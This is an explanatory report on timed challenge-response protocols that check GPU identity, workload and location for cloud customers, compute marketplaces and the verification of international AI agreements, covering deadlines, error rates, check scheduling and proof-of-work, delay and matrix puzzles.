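# Challenge-response protocols for checking that claimed hardware performed a computation

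## What the protocols check and how they are built

A challenge-response protocol for hardware tests a claim about a computer from outside it. One party, the prover, operates the machine and makes the claim. The other, the verifier, decides whether to accept the claim but cannot open the machine and has little reason to trust its software. The verifier therefore sends a question that the claimed hardware can answer quickly and other hardware cannot, then judges the claim by the answer and how long it took. The idea is decades old, but much recent work concerns graphics processing units (GPUs), the parallel processors that run most AI workloads.

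A company that rents an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU, by the hour gets a login, a model name, a region and a bill. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) lists what a dishonest provider could do: substitute a different GPU, move the job to another machine after the customer's first inspection, misstate where the data centre is, or pass off measurements from another machine as coming from the rented one. The customer can query the system to identify the GPU, but the provider controls the software that returns the answer.

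### One round

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, describe a complete round for this situation. Beforehand, the verifier has the prover load a large block of random data into the GPU's memory (60 gigabytes, in their experiments on an H100). Then, at a moment the prover cannot predict:

1. The verifier draws a set of nonces, fresh random values that make old or prepared answers useless.
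2. The verifier sends the nonces over the network and starts a clock.
3. The GPU combines the nonces with the stored data and runs many copies of a deliberately memory-hungry computation in parallel.
4. The GPU condenses all the outputs into one short value, which the prover sends back.
5. The verifier compares that value with the right answer, worked out in advance.
6. The verifier compares the elapsed time with a deadline, the longest response time it will accept.

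The verifier sends nonces *n* at time *t*₀ and receives a response *r* at time *t*₁. It accepts *r* only if *r* = *f*(*D*, *n*) and *t*₁ − *t*₀ ≤ *T*, where *f* is the agreed computation, *D* is the stored data, and *T* is the deadline. Other protocols change *f* and *D* but use the same rule. Choosing *T* is hard because honest machines sometimes respond late too.

The short value in step 4 comes from a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). Changing a single bit of the input scrambles the output, and nobody knows a practical way to recover an input from its output or to find two inputs with the same output. So 32 bytes can stand in for a very large computation, because a prover who alters any data the computation touches gets a different value. The same property lets someone commit to a file by publishing its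 hash, since they can't later swap the file for another. Hash functions also give the simplest proof of work, in which the prover searches for an input whose hash falls below a target. If one output in 2²⁴ qualifies, the search takes about 17 million trials on average, and the verifier checks the result by hashing once.

Without the nonce, a prover could record one honest answer and send it forever, which is called replay, or could compute the answer first and tamper with the machine afterwards. For these reasons, *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), a system for checking which code a GPU runs, makes dependence on an unpredictable challenge a design requirement. Not every proposal includes such a challenge. The certificate that Alpay and Alpay define binds together hashes of the test program, its settings and its measurements, but its formula contains no value that the verifier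 has just chosen, so freshness has to be ensured some other way.

### Cores, memory and distance

A GPU sits inside an ordinary server, the host, whose main processor (CPU) sends it programs and data over a PCIe link. The chip contains many streaming multiprocessors, which are clusters of arithmetic cores; Alpay and Alpay counted 132 on an Nvidia H200 and 148 on a B200. Besides general-purpose cores, the chip has matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, that multiply blocks of numbers at very high speed. Monfared and colleagues cite analyses finding that matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models. A challenge made of matrix products therefore uses the same circuits as an AI workload, while a hash puzzle mostly uses the general-purpose cores.

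Memory gets slower with distance from the cores. On the A100 GPU, Ivanov and colleagues report access times of about 4 clock cycles for a register, the storage right next to the arithmetic units, and about 30 for the memory shared by the cores of one multiprocessor. The next level is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is packaged with the chip and holds a data-centre GPU's model and data. Alpay and Alpay measured peak HBM read rates from about 880 gigabytes a second on an old V100 to almost 7,000 on a B200. The GPU reaches the host's memory over the PCIe link, which carries tens of gigabytes a second, and disk is slower still.

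A timed memory test exploits those ratios. Fetching *S* bytes over a link of bandwidth *B* adds a delay of roughly *S*/*B*, so fetching ten gigabytes at 50 gigabytes a second adds a fifth of a second. Monfared and colleagues ran their round with the data first in HBM and then in host memory, and the response times differed by more than 350 milliseconds.

A gap that size can be measured over the internet, but a gap of a few microseconds can't, because network delay varies by more than that. A verifier who relies on such small differences has to be close to the GPU. Network delay also limits how far away the prover can be. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the question was sent came from at most 100 kilometres away. A prover can add delay but can't remove it, so the delay gives a maximum distance but no minimum.

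### Four claims

When people say that a challenge-response protocol "verifies the computation", they could be making any of at least four claims, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

The narrowest claim a protocol can check is that the result is correct. A verifier can check this without knowing what hardware produced the result. Walfish and Blumberg's review *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* (2015) describes proof systems in which the prover returns an output with an encoded proof, and the verifier checks a few randomly chosen places in the proof without repeating the computation. Conversely, a genuine, busy, correctly identified GPU can return a wrong result because of a software bug.

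Two correct runs of the same GPU computation can give slightly different results. Computers round after each floating-point operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and a GPU's parallel threads don't always finish in the same order. *Validation of GPU Computation in Decentralized, Trustless Networks* (Boniardi, Bishop and Haire, 2025) reports that identical jobs on different GPUs give outputs that are statistically equivalent but differ in their bits. A verifier who demands an exact match will therefore reject honest provers. Hash-based challenges avoid this problem because they use integer arithmetic, which is exact.

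A second claim is that someone did a given amount of work in a given period. In *Proofs of Work and Bread Pudding Protocols*, Jakobsson and Juels (1999) call a puzzle (*w*, *p*)-hard if a prover who performs at most *w* steps on average between the start and end of the protocol convinces the verifier with probability at most *p*, plus or minus a negligible amount. Their definition allows the prover unlimited computation beforehand. They give the example of an early anti-spam scheme that built its puzzles from the addresses on a message and the current time. A spammer can predict all of these, so it could solve a large batch in advance and send everything at once. The solutions would be correct even though the work was done before the period being checked. The verifier also cannot tell from a solution which hardware produced it, and a rack of cheaper chips may have done so.

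A third claim is that a particular device, or a particular model of device, performed the computation. Identifying the device is easy to confuse with identifying the model. Alpay and Alpay timed memory accesses from each multiprocessor and assigned the resulting patterns to the right chip with 100% accuracy, but the two chips were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. This is good evidence that a customer could detect when one product has been swapped for the other. For telling apart two chips of the same model, they rely on earlier work by others. Correct identification also doesn't establish the first two claims, since the right H100 can run the wrong program or no program.

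The last claim is that the device did nothing else in the meantime. An idle GPU satisfies this claim without doing any work. The troublesome case is a GPU that answers every challenge on time but trains a hidden model in between. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking that declared uses of AI chips are accurate and checking that there are no undeclared uses as separate goals.

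Challenges can give some evidence that a chip is running other work, because two programs on one chip slow each other down. In experiments by Monfared and colleagues, a matrix puzzle took an H100 2.3 seconds on average, and 4.7 seconds with a 72-billion-parameter language model running alongside. But a prover could avoid this slowdown by pausing the other job when a challenge arrives, and the experiments include no adversary and no error rates. The alternative is to monitor the chip continuously. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a probe clamped to a GPU's power supply and a statistical model fitted only to recordings of the declared work, so the verifier needs no examples of cheating.

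### What the verifier can trust

How much an accepted answer proves depends on what the verifier can already trust. In the worst case, it can trust nothing at the prover's end, because the host may lie and someone may have modified the GPU's internal software. The verifier then has only its own clock, random numbers and knowledge of what the claimed hardware can do. Monfared and colleagues concentrate on this case, and they say their measurements serve as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs".

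Some protocols trust part of the host. Ivanov and colleagues put the verifier in an enclave, a protected region of the host's CPU that the operating system cannot read or alter. The PCIe link between the CPU and GPU has a latency of about 500 nanoseconds, so the verifier can detect delays too small to measure over the internet. But the design inherits every weakness of the enclave. Monfared and colleagues list several published attacks that broke Intel's enclaves. The verifier must also know the GPU's exact model, number of cores and clock speed.

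A third option is to trust the chip maker. Recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs contain a secret that the manufacturer fused into the chip. They use a key derived from it to sign an attestation report, which states the device's identity and software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu et al., 2025) describes how the verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, checks with an Nvidia service whether any have been revoked, and compares the report with the expected firmware and driver. For a verifier who trusts Nvidia and trusts that the key is secret, this is much stronger evidence of the device's identity than timing.

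Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that commercial vendors are unlikely to convince a foreign state that they can resist their own government. His design requires physical security. Cameras or guards monitor who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and inspectors check the wiring. Signing keys, seals and chip fingerprints provide extra layers of security. Guards make it harder to cheat in ways that no puzzle handles well on its own, such as running a hidden cable to a second machine.

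### Who would use them

A cloud tenant's concerns are mostly commercial. It might pay for one GPU and get another, or have its data processed in the wrong country. The tenant can usually run any program on the rented machine, so it can easily send challenges, but many rented GPUs don't give it a signed report.

Open compute marketplaces, where strangers rent out their GPUs, often for crypto tokens, face a cruder problem, which is that suppliers can collect rewards for fake GPUs. In April 2024 the chief executive of one such marketplace, io.net, reported a spike of about 1.8 million fake GPUs trying to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The company's page *Proof of Work* describes an hourly hash puzzle and a check of the GPU's memory size, because devices with similar hashing speeds could otherwise overstate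 their capacity. Suppliers can expect up to 15 minutes of load per hour. A device can fail by giving a wrong answer, by running out of time, or because another job already occupies its memory. The company acknowledges that a correctly configured device will occasionally time out by bad luck.

Verification would be hardest for states checking an agreement on AI. Baker and colleagues consider overseeing thousands of chips over several months, against governments determined to conceal violations. Cankaya assumes that the prover is a state working with all its domestic companies, and that the verifier is also an adversary, willing to steal model weights and code during an inspection. The protocol must therefore limit what the verifier learns as well as what the prover can hide, a constraint that ordinary cloud customers don't face.

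### Where the ideas came from

The puzzles were first proposed as a way to limit junk mail. In *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor suggested making senders compute a moderately hard function for each message, so that sending a million messages would take a prohibitive amount of computation. Adam Back later rediscovered the idea and used it in Hashcash, as Abadi and colleagues note in *Moderately Hard Memory Bound Functions* (2003). In *Towards uncheatable benchmarks* (1993), Cai, Lipton and colleagues came closer to this report's subject by seeking tests of a machine's speed whose results people could trust without a referee.

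Gassend, Clarke and colleagues introduced physical fingerprints in *Silicon Physical Random Functions* (2002), arguing that a complex circuit could identify the individual chip that carries it. In *Controlled Physical Unknown Functions* (2002), the same group proposed certificates that a specific computation had run on a specific processor. In *Establishing the Genuinity of Remote Computer Systems*, Kennell and Jamieson (2003) had a remote computer calculate a checksum over its own software and mix in side effects of its memory hardware, so that a simulator would be too slow to meet the deadline. Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004) implemented a successful attack on this scheme in *Side Effects Are Not Sufficient to Authenticate Software* and argued that all schemes of its class were unlikely to succeed without trusted hardware.

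In later work on AI policy, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) called for secure hardware for machine learning and precise measurement of computing power in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, so that outsiders could test developers' claims about their systems. In 2022, Ivanov and colleagues implemented the timed checksum on the A100 GPU and added a trusted enclave, which the 2003 scheme had lacked. Monfared and colleagues published their memory and matrix tests in 2026.

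## Deadlines, random timing and error rates

A deadline separates honest provers from dishonest ones only if the slowest honest answer arrives before the fastest dishonest one. Suppose the honest computation takes at most *H* and the fastest way of cheating takes at least *C*, while the network round trip takes between *r* and *R*. The verifier sees only the total time, so it has to allow for an honest prover on a slow network and a cheat on a fast one. It needs a deadline *T* such that

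*H* + *R* ≤ *T* < *C* + *r*.

Such a deadline exists only if *C* − *H* > *R* − *r*, meaning that cheating must add more time than the network delay can vary. A long delay is not a problem if it is steady. A cautious verifier still sets *r* to zero, because the prover might find a faster route than the usual one.

In 2005, Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, in *Pioneer*, used this reasoning to choose the length of a challenge. A PC had to compute a checksum over its own code by running a short loop many times. The cheapest forgery they found cost an extra 0.6 clock cycles per pass. They then imagined the best possible cheat, with no network delay and all its data already in the processor's cache, and estimated that these advantages were worth 0.2516 milliseconds. With *n* passes, *o* extra cycles per pass and a clock speed of *c*, the forgery costs *n* × *o*/*c* seconds. That outweighs an advantage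 of *a* seconds if

*n* > *c* × *a*/*o*.

At 2.8 GHz this comes to about 1.17 million passes. They rounded up to 1.25 million, then doubled that to leave room for network variation. They set the deadline at the honest running time plus 0.25 milliseconds, their upper bound on the round trip. The method works because the extra time forgery takes grows with every pass and the network delay doesn't, so a longer challenge can make a tiny difference per pass measurable.

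### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is the rejection of an honest answer, and a miss is the acceptance of a dishonest one. Seshadri and colleagues challenged their PC every two minutes for two hours from each of two places on the network. They had no misses, but at one place 5 of 60 honest answers came too late. At that rate, a verifier sending a challenge every two minutes would raise 60 false alarms a day about a single honest machine. They suggested measuring the round-trip time just before each challenge to set the deadline, but a dishonest prover could respond slowly to the measurement to get a longer deadline.

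Real response times have no hard maximum, so a later deadline means fewer false alarms but more misses. In *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*, Doku and Dinda (2025) timed a small ARM board on a challenge that read its 192 kilobytes of fast memory 500 times in random order. Honest runs took 9.59 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 185 microseconds. Runs that swapped a single word in and out of slower memory on each pass took about 1,000 or 4,000 microseconds longer, depending on which memory they used. If the times follow a bell curve and the verifier sets the deadline three standard deviations above the honest average, about 1 in 740 honest answers will be late, and about 1 in 4,000 of the faster cheats will meet the deadline.

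Doku and Dinda report no misses, and no false alarms except under one detection rule, which gave a rate of 9%. Another of their rules flags the most extreme 5% of honest runs by definition, so its reported false alarm rate of zero is hard to explain. They had only 50 runs of each kind, which is too few to confirm rates that low. Even after 50 runs without an error, the true rate could be as high as 6%.

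Real response times do not always follow a bell curve. In *New Results for Timing-Based Attestation*, Kovah, Kallenberg and colleagues tested a similar checksum on 31 identical office PCs across ten network links. Each check took about 110 milliseconds, and forgery slowed it by 1.7% on average. They set limits three standard deviations either side of one PC's average and applied them to the others. On a bell curve, 1 answer in 370 would fall outside such limits, but one PC had 9 out of 190 outside the limits taken from another. These stray answers never came more than two in a row, whereas the forgery produced long runs of them. The verifier can therefore wait for several late answers in a row before raising an alarm. If each honest answer independently has a 1% chance of being late, the chance that three given answers in a row are all late is one in a million. Late answers from an overheated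 chip are not independent, because they come together.

### How many rounds

A verifier can also average over many rounds. Suppose honest times have standard deviation *s*₁, dishonest times have standard deviation *s*₂, and the two averages differ by *d*. Over *n* independent rounds, the standard deviation of the average shrinks to *s*₁/√*n* or *s*₂/√*n*. To limit false alarms, the verifier places its threshold *z*₁ of these smaller standard deviations above the honest average. To limit misses, the threshold must also lie *z*₂ of them below the dishonest average. Both margins have to fit inside the gap *d*, which gives

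*n* ≈ ((*z*₁*s*₁ + *z*₂*s*₂)/*d*)².

A *z* of 1.64 corresponds to a 5% error rate and 2.33 to 1%. Halving the gap quadruples the number of rounds.

The number of rounds needed depends heavily on the type of puzzle. In a proof of work, each attempt succeeds or fails by luck, so solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. On a T4, an older Nvidia GPU, Monfared and colleagues measured an average solving time of 19.0 seconds when the chip was otherwise idle and 33.3 seconds when it was also running a small language model. By the formula, telling these apart with 1% error rates takes about 73 rounds, or 23 minutes of continuous hashing. A verifiable delay function, which the prover must compute step by step, involves no luck. In one set of runs on the same GPU, it took an average of 5.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds, and running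 language models alongside raised the average to between 6.0 and 9.3 seconds, a large enough difference to detect in one round.

The threshold also needs a margin for random variation in solving times. Monfared and colleagues' main decision rule for continuous puzzles accepts a prover if its average solving time is no longer than expected at the minimum permitted speed. A prover working at exactly that speed would fail nearly half the time. A better test in their appendix uses the exact distribution of the total solving time. For 20 rounds and a 5% false alarm rate, it allows a total of about 28 expected solving times instead of 20, plus an allowance for network delay. A machine at half the minimum speed would then pass about 7% of the time.

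Averaging reduces only errors that vary independently from round to round. If the verifier's reference time is wrong, averaging a thousand rounds gives a precise result that is still wrong. A prover can also cheat in some rounds and respond honestly in others. If it cheats in half of them, the gap between its average response time and an honest prover's halves, and the verifier needs roughly four times as many rounds to detect the cheating.

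### Checking a sample

A verifier with many items to check, such as stored files or records of past jobs, can check a random sample. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues do this in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* to test whether a server still holds a client's data. The server proves that it has a random set of blocks, and the client doesn't have to download the whole file.

If a fraction *p* of the items is false, a random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent checks catch at least one is therefore

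1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* = 1% of the items are false and the verifier checks *n* = 300 at random, the chance of catching at least one false item is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of items barely matters, so 300 checks work about as well for a million items as for a hundred thousand. The fraction that are false matters much more. If only one item in a thousand is false, 300 checks catch one 26% of the time, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to get back to 95%. Sampling therefore works well against a prover who cheats often but is likely to miss one who needs to cheat only once.

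The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false item. If each check has a miss rate *b*, then *p* × (1 − *b*) replaces *p*. False alarms accumulate in the same way. A test that wrongly rejects 1% of honest items has a 95% chance of rejecting at least one of 300 items from an honest prover. A verifier that treats a single failure as proof of cheating needs a far lower false alarm rate, or a second test for items that fail.

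### When to check

If challenges came at regular intervals, a prover could use the chip for something else in between and return to compliance just before the next one. Monfared and colleagues therefore choose the wait before each memory check uniformly at random between 0 and 120 seconds. They also considered exponential waits, under which the chance of a check in the next second doesn't depend on how long ago the last one came, but saw "no practical advantage" in them.

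Exponential waits between checks work better than uniform waits against a prover who times its cheating. If waits are uniform between 0 and 120 seconds, the chance of another check within 10 seconds of the last is 10/120, or 8.3%. With exponential waits that have the same 60-second average, it is 1 − e^(−10/60), or 15.4%. A prover who cheats only in the first 10 seconds after each check therefore runs about half the risk under the uniform schedule. That schedule also tells the prover when to stop cheating, because once 110 seconds have passed without a check, one is certain within the next 10.

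Over many checks with uniform waits, this prover gets an average of 115 seconds of hidden work for each time it is caught. With exponential waits, it averages 60 seconds, whatever timing it chooses. The prover could use most of each 10-second window for hidden work, since copying 60 gigabytes of challenge data back into the GPU at 50 gigabytes a second takes only 1.2 seconds.

Exponential waits are safer than uniform ones against a prover who plans when to cheat, because the prover can't tell in advance which gaps will be long. Monfared and colleagues prefer uniform waits because they rule out long gaps, whereas about 14% of exponential waits with a 60-second mean last more than two minutes. Uniform waits also do better against a prover who starts cheating at an arbitrary moment and doesn't stop. That prover will face a check after 40 seconds on average under the uniform schedule, compared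 with 60 under the exponential one.

Random timing hides when a challenge will come, but the prover knows as soon as it arrives. Kovah and colleagues identify three conditions that let a prover comply only while being checked. The prover must know that a check is about to start, have an unchecked place to move whatever it is hiding, and be able to put it back soon after the check ends. They built an attack that met all three conditions, and their own checksum never detected it. Removing any one condition keeps the attack from succeeding every time. For example, they propose running overlapping checks on several processors in random order, so that a prover that resumes cheating when one check ends may still be undergoing another. For a test of stored data, the deadline has to be shorter than the time needed to copy the data back.

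### Ways to cheat

Six general strategies apply to almost any timed challenge, and each calls for a different design rule.

| Way to cheat | Design rule |
|---|---|
| Prepare answers in advance | Choose the challenge at random, after the prover has fixed whatever it tests |
| Replay an old answer | Put a fresh nonce in every challenge |
| Use a faster algorithm | Use a function whose fastest method is known |
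| Use faster or overclocked hardware | Make cheating several times slower than honesty, and set deadlines by the fastest machine the prover could have |
| Get help from other machines | Use work that is hard to divide, and limit or time the prover's connections |
| Comply only while being checked | Check at unpredictable moments, with too little time to restore the honest state |

A nonce stops a prover from preparing answers in advance only if there are too many possible nonces to compute an answer for each. Kovah and colleagues used a 32-bit nonce, which allows about 4.3 billion different challenges. They estimated that a table of every answer would take about 100 gigabytes. That was too much for a typical office PC, and Windows moved their code in memory at each restart, so a cheating prover would have had to rebuild the table every time. A large server could easily hold such a table,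 but no machine could hold one for a 128-bit nonce.

The order of events also matters in Freivalds' algorithm, which quickly checks a claimed matrix product by multiplying both sides by a random vector instead of repeating the whole multiplication. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) points out that a prover who knows the vector beforehand can construct a wrong product that passes. Publishing the vector in advance, so that anyone can repeat the check later, therefore lets the prover cheat. The paper proposes calculating the vector from a hash of the claimed product, so that changing the product also changes the vector. In its test, this caught all four wrong products. A prover can still try wrong products in private until one produces a vector that lets it pass, so the check must be strict enough to make that search impractical.

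Faster algorithms are harder to rule out, because the verifier has to show that nobody can find one. Seshadri and colleagues said that proving their checksum was the fastest possible was an open problem. They also found places where they could insert idle instructions without slowing it down, so the processor had spare capacity that a cheat might use. In *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, Gligor and Woo (2019) proved such a result for a different function. Their challenge treats the contents of memory as the coefficients of a polynomial, mixes in random values, and evaluates it by repeated multiplication and addition. On their mathematical model of a computer, no other program achieves both the minimum time and the minimum memory.

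A polynomial can be split into two parts that separate cores evaluate at the same time. Doku and Dinda, who built their test on this function, argue that extra parallel hardware can't speed it up because each step needs the result of the one before. That is true of the program they wrote, but not of the split version. A verifier who relies on their argument has to account for every core the prover could use.

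A prover can also get help from another machine. Kovah and colleagues had one PC forward its challenge to an identical PC on the same local network, which added about 1.5 milliseconds. A slower laptop took 128 milliseconds to answer the challenge itself but only 111 milliseconds when it forwarded the challenge to a faster PC, so a deadline suited to the laptop would have accepted the relayed answer. Seshadri and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the prover could communicate only with the verifier, for instance because a single cable connected the two.

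### Knowing the best possible speed

The verifier has to know the honest device's fastest possible response time, which may be shorter than its usual one. If the device is faster than the verifier believes, a cheat can use the difference to hide its extra work. A smaller margin leaves less room for error in the verifier's estimate. In the 2005 checksum, forgery added about half a millisecond to a run of roughly 49, so a processor running about 1% faster than expected would cancel it out. Seshadri and colleagues therefore assumed that the verifier knew the exact processor model, clock speed and memory delay, and that nobody had overclocked the machine. The margin is even smaller in the ARM board test, where the smaller cheat adds 1 millisecond in 9.59 seconds, or about 0.01%. A test of whether data sits in GPU memory tolerates much larger errors, because HBM is many times faster than the PCIe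 link and no plausible overclocking would close that gap.

Underestimating a chip's speed also leaves some of its computing power free when the puzzle is meant to keep the chip busy. Suppose the verifier calibrates the puzzle with code that reaches only 80% of the chip's maximum speed. A prover with code that reaches full speed can meet every deadline and use a fifth of the chip's time for other work. More rounds won't reveal this, because every answer is correct and on time. If the verifier overestimates the chip's speed, honest provers miss deadlines.

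The best speed is also hard to establish with a single measurement. Doku and Dinda warn that an overheated board that has slowed its clock can take tens of milliseconds longer than usual, which is several times the delay they are trying to detect. If a verifier calibrated on a hot board, it would set a deadline loose enough to allow cheating on a cool one. They recommend fixing the clock speed, letting the processor cool before each challenge, and recalibrating whenever the power supply, cooling or firmware changes.

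Calibration also requires a trustworthy machine. Kovah and colleagues list three options: a vendor could publish expected times for each processor, the customer could measure a machine known to be clean, or the verifier could time the prover's own machine on its first run. The last is the easiest, but a prover who plans to cheat can deliberately slow down that first run.

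## Puzzles that measure computing speed

A verifier can measure a chip's speed by setting it a task that needs a known amount of arithmetic and timing the answer. Monfared and colleagues adapted three such tasks to GPUs: searching for a hash, squaring a number repeatedly and multiplying large matrices. Each keeps a different part of the chip busy, and they differ in how much luck affects the solving time and how much computation the verifier needs to check the answer.

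### Hash search

In a proof of work, the prover tries one value after another until the hash of the nonce and the value together falls below a target. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the prover makes *R* tries a second, a solution takes 1/(*Rp*) seconds on average. The verifier chose *p*, so it can estimate *R* by timing enough solutions.

Halving *p* should double the average solving time. Monfared and colleagues collected 300 solutions on a T4 at each of four difficulties, each twice as hard as the last. The average times were 18.6, 41.9, 73.6 and 137.7 seconds. The averages don't exactly double because solving times vary so much that even an average of 300 has a standard error of about 6%.

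The choice of hash function determines which hardware does well. Bitcoin uses SHA-256, and manufacturers sell chips that compute only this function and do so far faster than any GPU. Monfared and colleagues instead use Argon2, a memory-hard function, which reduces the advantage of specialised chips. Each try fills a block of memory (a megabyte in their tests) and reads it back in an order that depends on the data. This loads the GPU's memory and general-purpose cores but leaves its tensor cores idle.

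Search speeds add up across machines. If ten machines try different values, the time they take to find a solution has the same distribution as for one machine ten times as fast. The verifier therefore learns only the total hashing speed available to the prover.

### Repeated squaring

A verifiable delay function takes the luck out of the solving time. The prover starts from a number *g*, which it derives from the nonce. It squares *g*, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number *M*, squares that, and so on, *T* times in all. The result is

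*y* = *g*^(2^*T*) mod *M*.

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand cores finish a chain no sooner than one.

*M* is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who knows them can skip most of the work. Take *M* = 7 × 11 = 77 and *g* = 4. Repeated squaring modulo 77 gives 16, 25, 9, 4 and then 16 again, so the sequence repeats every four steps. Ten squarings therefore give the same result as two, which is 25. Anyone who knows the primes can calculate when the sequence will repeat. When the primes have hundreds of digits, the cycle is too long to run through, and nobody knows a practical way to find its length without knowing the primes.

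So the prover must not choose *M*. A verifier who chooses *M* can use the shortcut to compute the correct answer, and then needs only a hash of the prover's result to check that result.

A verifier who doesn't know the primes needs a proof. Monfared and colleagues use one that Benjamin Wesolowski devised. Once the prover has *y*, both sides derive a prime ℓ from a hash of *g*, *y* and *T*. Dividing 2^*T* by ℓ gives a quotient *q* and a remainder *r*. The prover sends π = *g*^*q*, and the verifier checks that

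π^ℓ × *g*^*r* = *y* (mod *M*).

An honest answer passes because the exponents on the left add up to *q*ℓ + *r* = 2^*T*. The check takes a few hundred multiplications, while a chain of modest length takes a million squarings. The prime ℓ has to depend on *y*, because a prover who knew ℓ beforehand could pick any π and compute a matching *y*.

One chain would occupy only a small part of a GPU, so Monfared and colleagues ran 256 at once on the T4. With 2²⁰ (about a million) squarings per chain, the batch took 5.2 seconds. Chains two and four times as long took 10.3 and 20.4 seconds. Squaring large integers uses the GPU's general-purpose cores and puts much less demand on memory than Argon2 does.

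The verifier learns from a correct answer that the prover has had the nonce for at least as long as the fastest available processor needs for *T* squarings. This is weak evidence of a GPU, because a single GPU core is slower than a good CPU core and a server CPU could finish one chain sooner. The GPU's only advantage is the number of chains it can run at once, so the verifier should add chains until the batch starts to take longer. With fewer chains, some of the GPU's cores are idle and the prover could use them for something else.

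### Matrix multiplication

Neither of these puzzles uses the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI workloads. Monfared and colleagues' matrix puzzle does:

1. The verifier sends a random seed.
2. The prover expands the seed into two *N* × *N* matrices of pseudorandom numbers, *A* and *B*.
3. The GPU multiplies them to get *C*.
4. The prover hashes *C* together with the seed. If the hash is above a target, it hashes the seed to get a new one and returns to step 2.
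5. When a hash falls below the target, the prover sends *C* and the number of tries it took.
6. The verifier regenerates *A* and *B*, repeats the hash and checks that *C* = *AB*.

The textbook method computes each of the *N*² entries of *C* with *N* multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes about 2*N*³ operations. For the size they used, *N* = 32,768, that is about 7 × 10¹³ operations. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so one product takes at least 0.07 seconds.

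The verifier can check *C* with far less work by using Freivalds' algorithm, which dates from 1977. The verifier picks a random vector *r* of zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *r*. If *C* = *AB*, then *A*(*Br*) = *Cr* for every *r*. The verifier only multiplies matrices by vectors, and each multiplication takes about 2*N*² operations.

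Suppose *C* is wrong. Then *D* = *AB* − *C* has at least one nonzero entry, *d*, in some row *i* and column *j*. The check passes only if every entry of *Dr* is zero, including the *i*-th, which equals

*d* × *r*ⱼ + (terms that don't involve *r*ⱼ).

Whatever the other entries of *r* are, at most one of the values *r*ⱼ = 0 and *r*ⱼ = 1 makes this sum zero. The two values are equally likely, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. The probability that it passes *k* rounds with independent vectors is at most 2^(−*k*).

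Each round takes three matrix-vector products. Monfared and colleagues used five rounds, which take 30*N*² operations, or about 3.2 × 10¹⁰. Re-execution would take 2,200 times as many. With five rounds, the chance of missing an error is at most 1 in 32. Twenty rounds would reduce that limit to one in a million and take about 1.3 × 10¹¹ operations.

Five rounds are too few for this puzzle, because a matrix with one wrong entry has a 1 in 32 chance of passing them and can save the prover a lot of work. An honest prover multiplies two new matrices for each try, while a dishonest one could compute a single product and then keep changing one entry until the hash falls below the target, which takes only one hash per try.

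### Rounding and the size of the answer

Rounding makes this kind of cheating easier. Freivalds' proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the tensor cores multiply 16-bit floating-point numbers and add the results in 32 bits, so *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ slightly even when the GPU works correctly. Monfared and colleagues suggest accepting any difference below a small tolerance. Many slightly different matrices then count as correct, so the prover could vary the last digits of one entry until the hash meets the target. The result would pass however many rounds the verifier ran.

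Exact arithmetic prevents this because it allows only one correct matrix. Monfared and colleagues mention arithmetic modulo a large prime as the usual remedy. Many tensor cores can also multiply small integers exactly. If the entries of *A* and *B* lie between −64 and 64, no entry of a product this size exceeds 1.4 × 10⁸, which fits in a 32-bit integer.

The product *C* is also very large, with more than a billion entries that take up 4.3 gigabytes at 32 bits each. Sending it over a 10-gigabit link takes 3.4 seconds, longer than the average time Monfared and colleagues report for solving the puzzle on an idle H100. In their general procedure, the GPU returns only a single hash. That is enough for a verifier who already knows the right answer, but not for Freivalds' check, which needs *C* itself to calculate *Cr*. Asking the prover for *Cr* instead doesn't help, because the prover could calculate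 *A*(*Br*), as the verifier does, without multiplying the matrices.

A verifier with its own GPU could recompute the winning product and compare hashes. If a solution takes a thousand tries on average, this takes about a thousandth of the prover's work. Both GPUs would have to produce identical bits, which is another reason to use exact arithmetic.

### Solving puzzles on a busy chip

Monfared and colleagues timed each puzzle on an otherwise idle GPU and then alongside language models of different sizes. The table gives average solving times in seconds.

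| Also running | Hash search (T4) | Repeated squaring (T4) | Matrix puzzle (H100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.0 | 5.13 | 2.26 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 33.3 | 6.87 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 51.6 | 9.25 | 3.80 |
| Llama 2, using 12 GB of memory | – | 6.04 | – |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | – | – | 4.69 |

Every model slowed every puzzle it ran alongside, but a longer delay did not reliably mean a larger model. Llama 2 used six times as much memory as TinyLlama but slowed the squaring puzzle less. Monfared and colleagues explain that some models rely mainly on tensor cores and others on general-purpose cores. A verifier looking for hidden work would therefore benefit from using both the squaring puzzle and the matrix puzzle.

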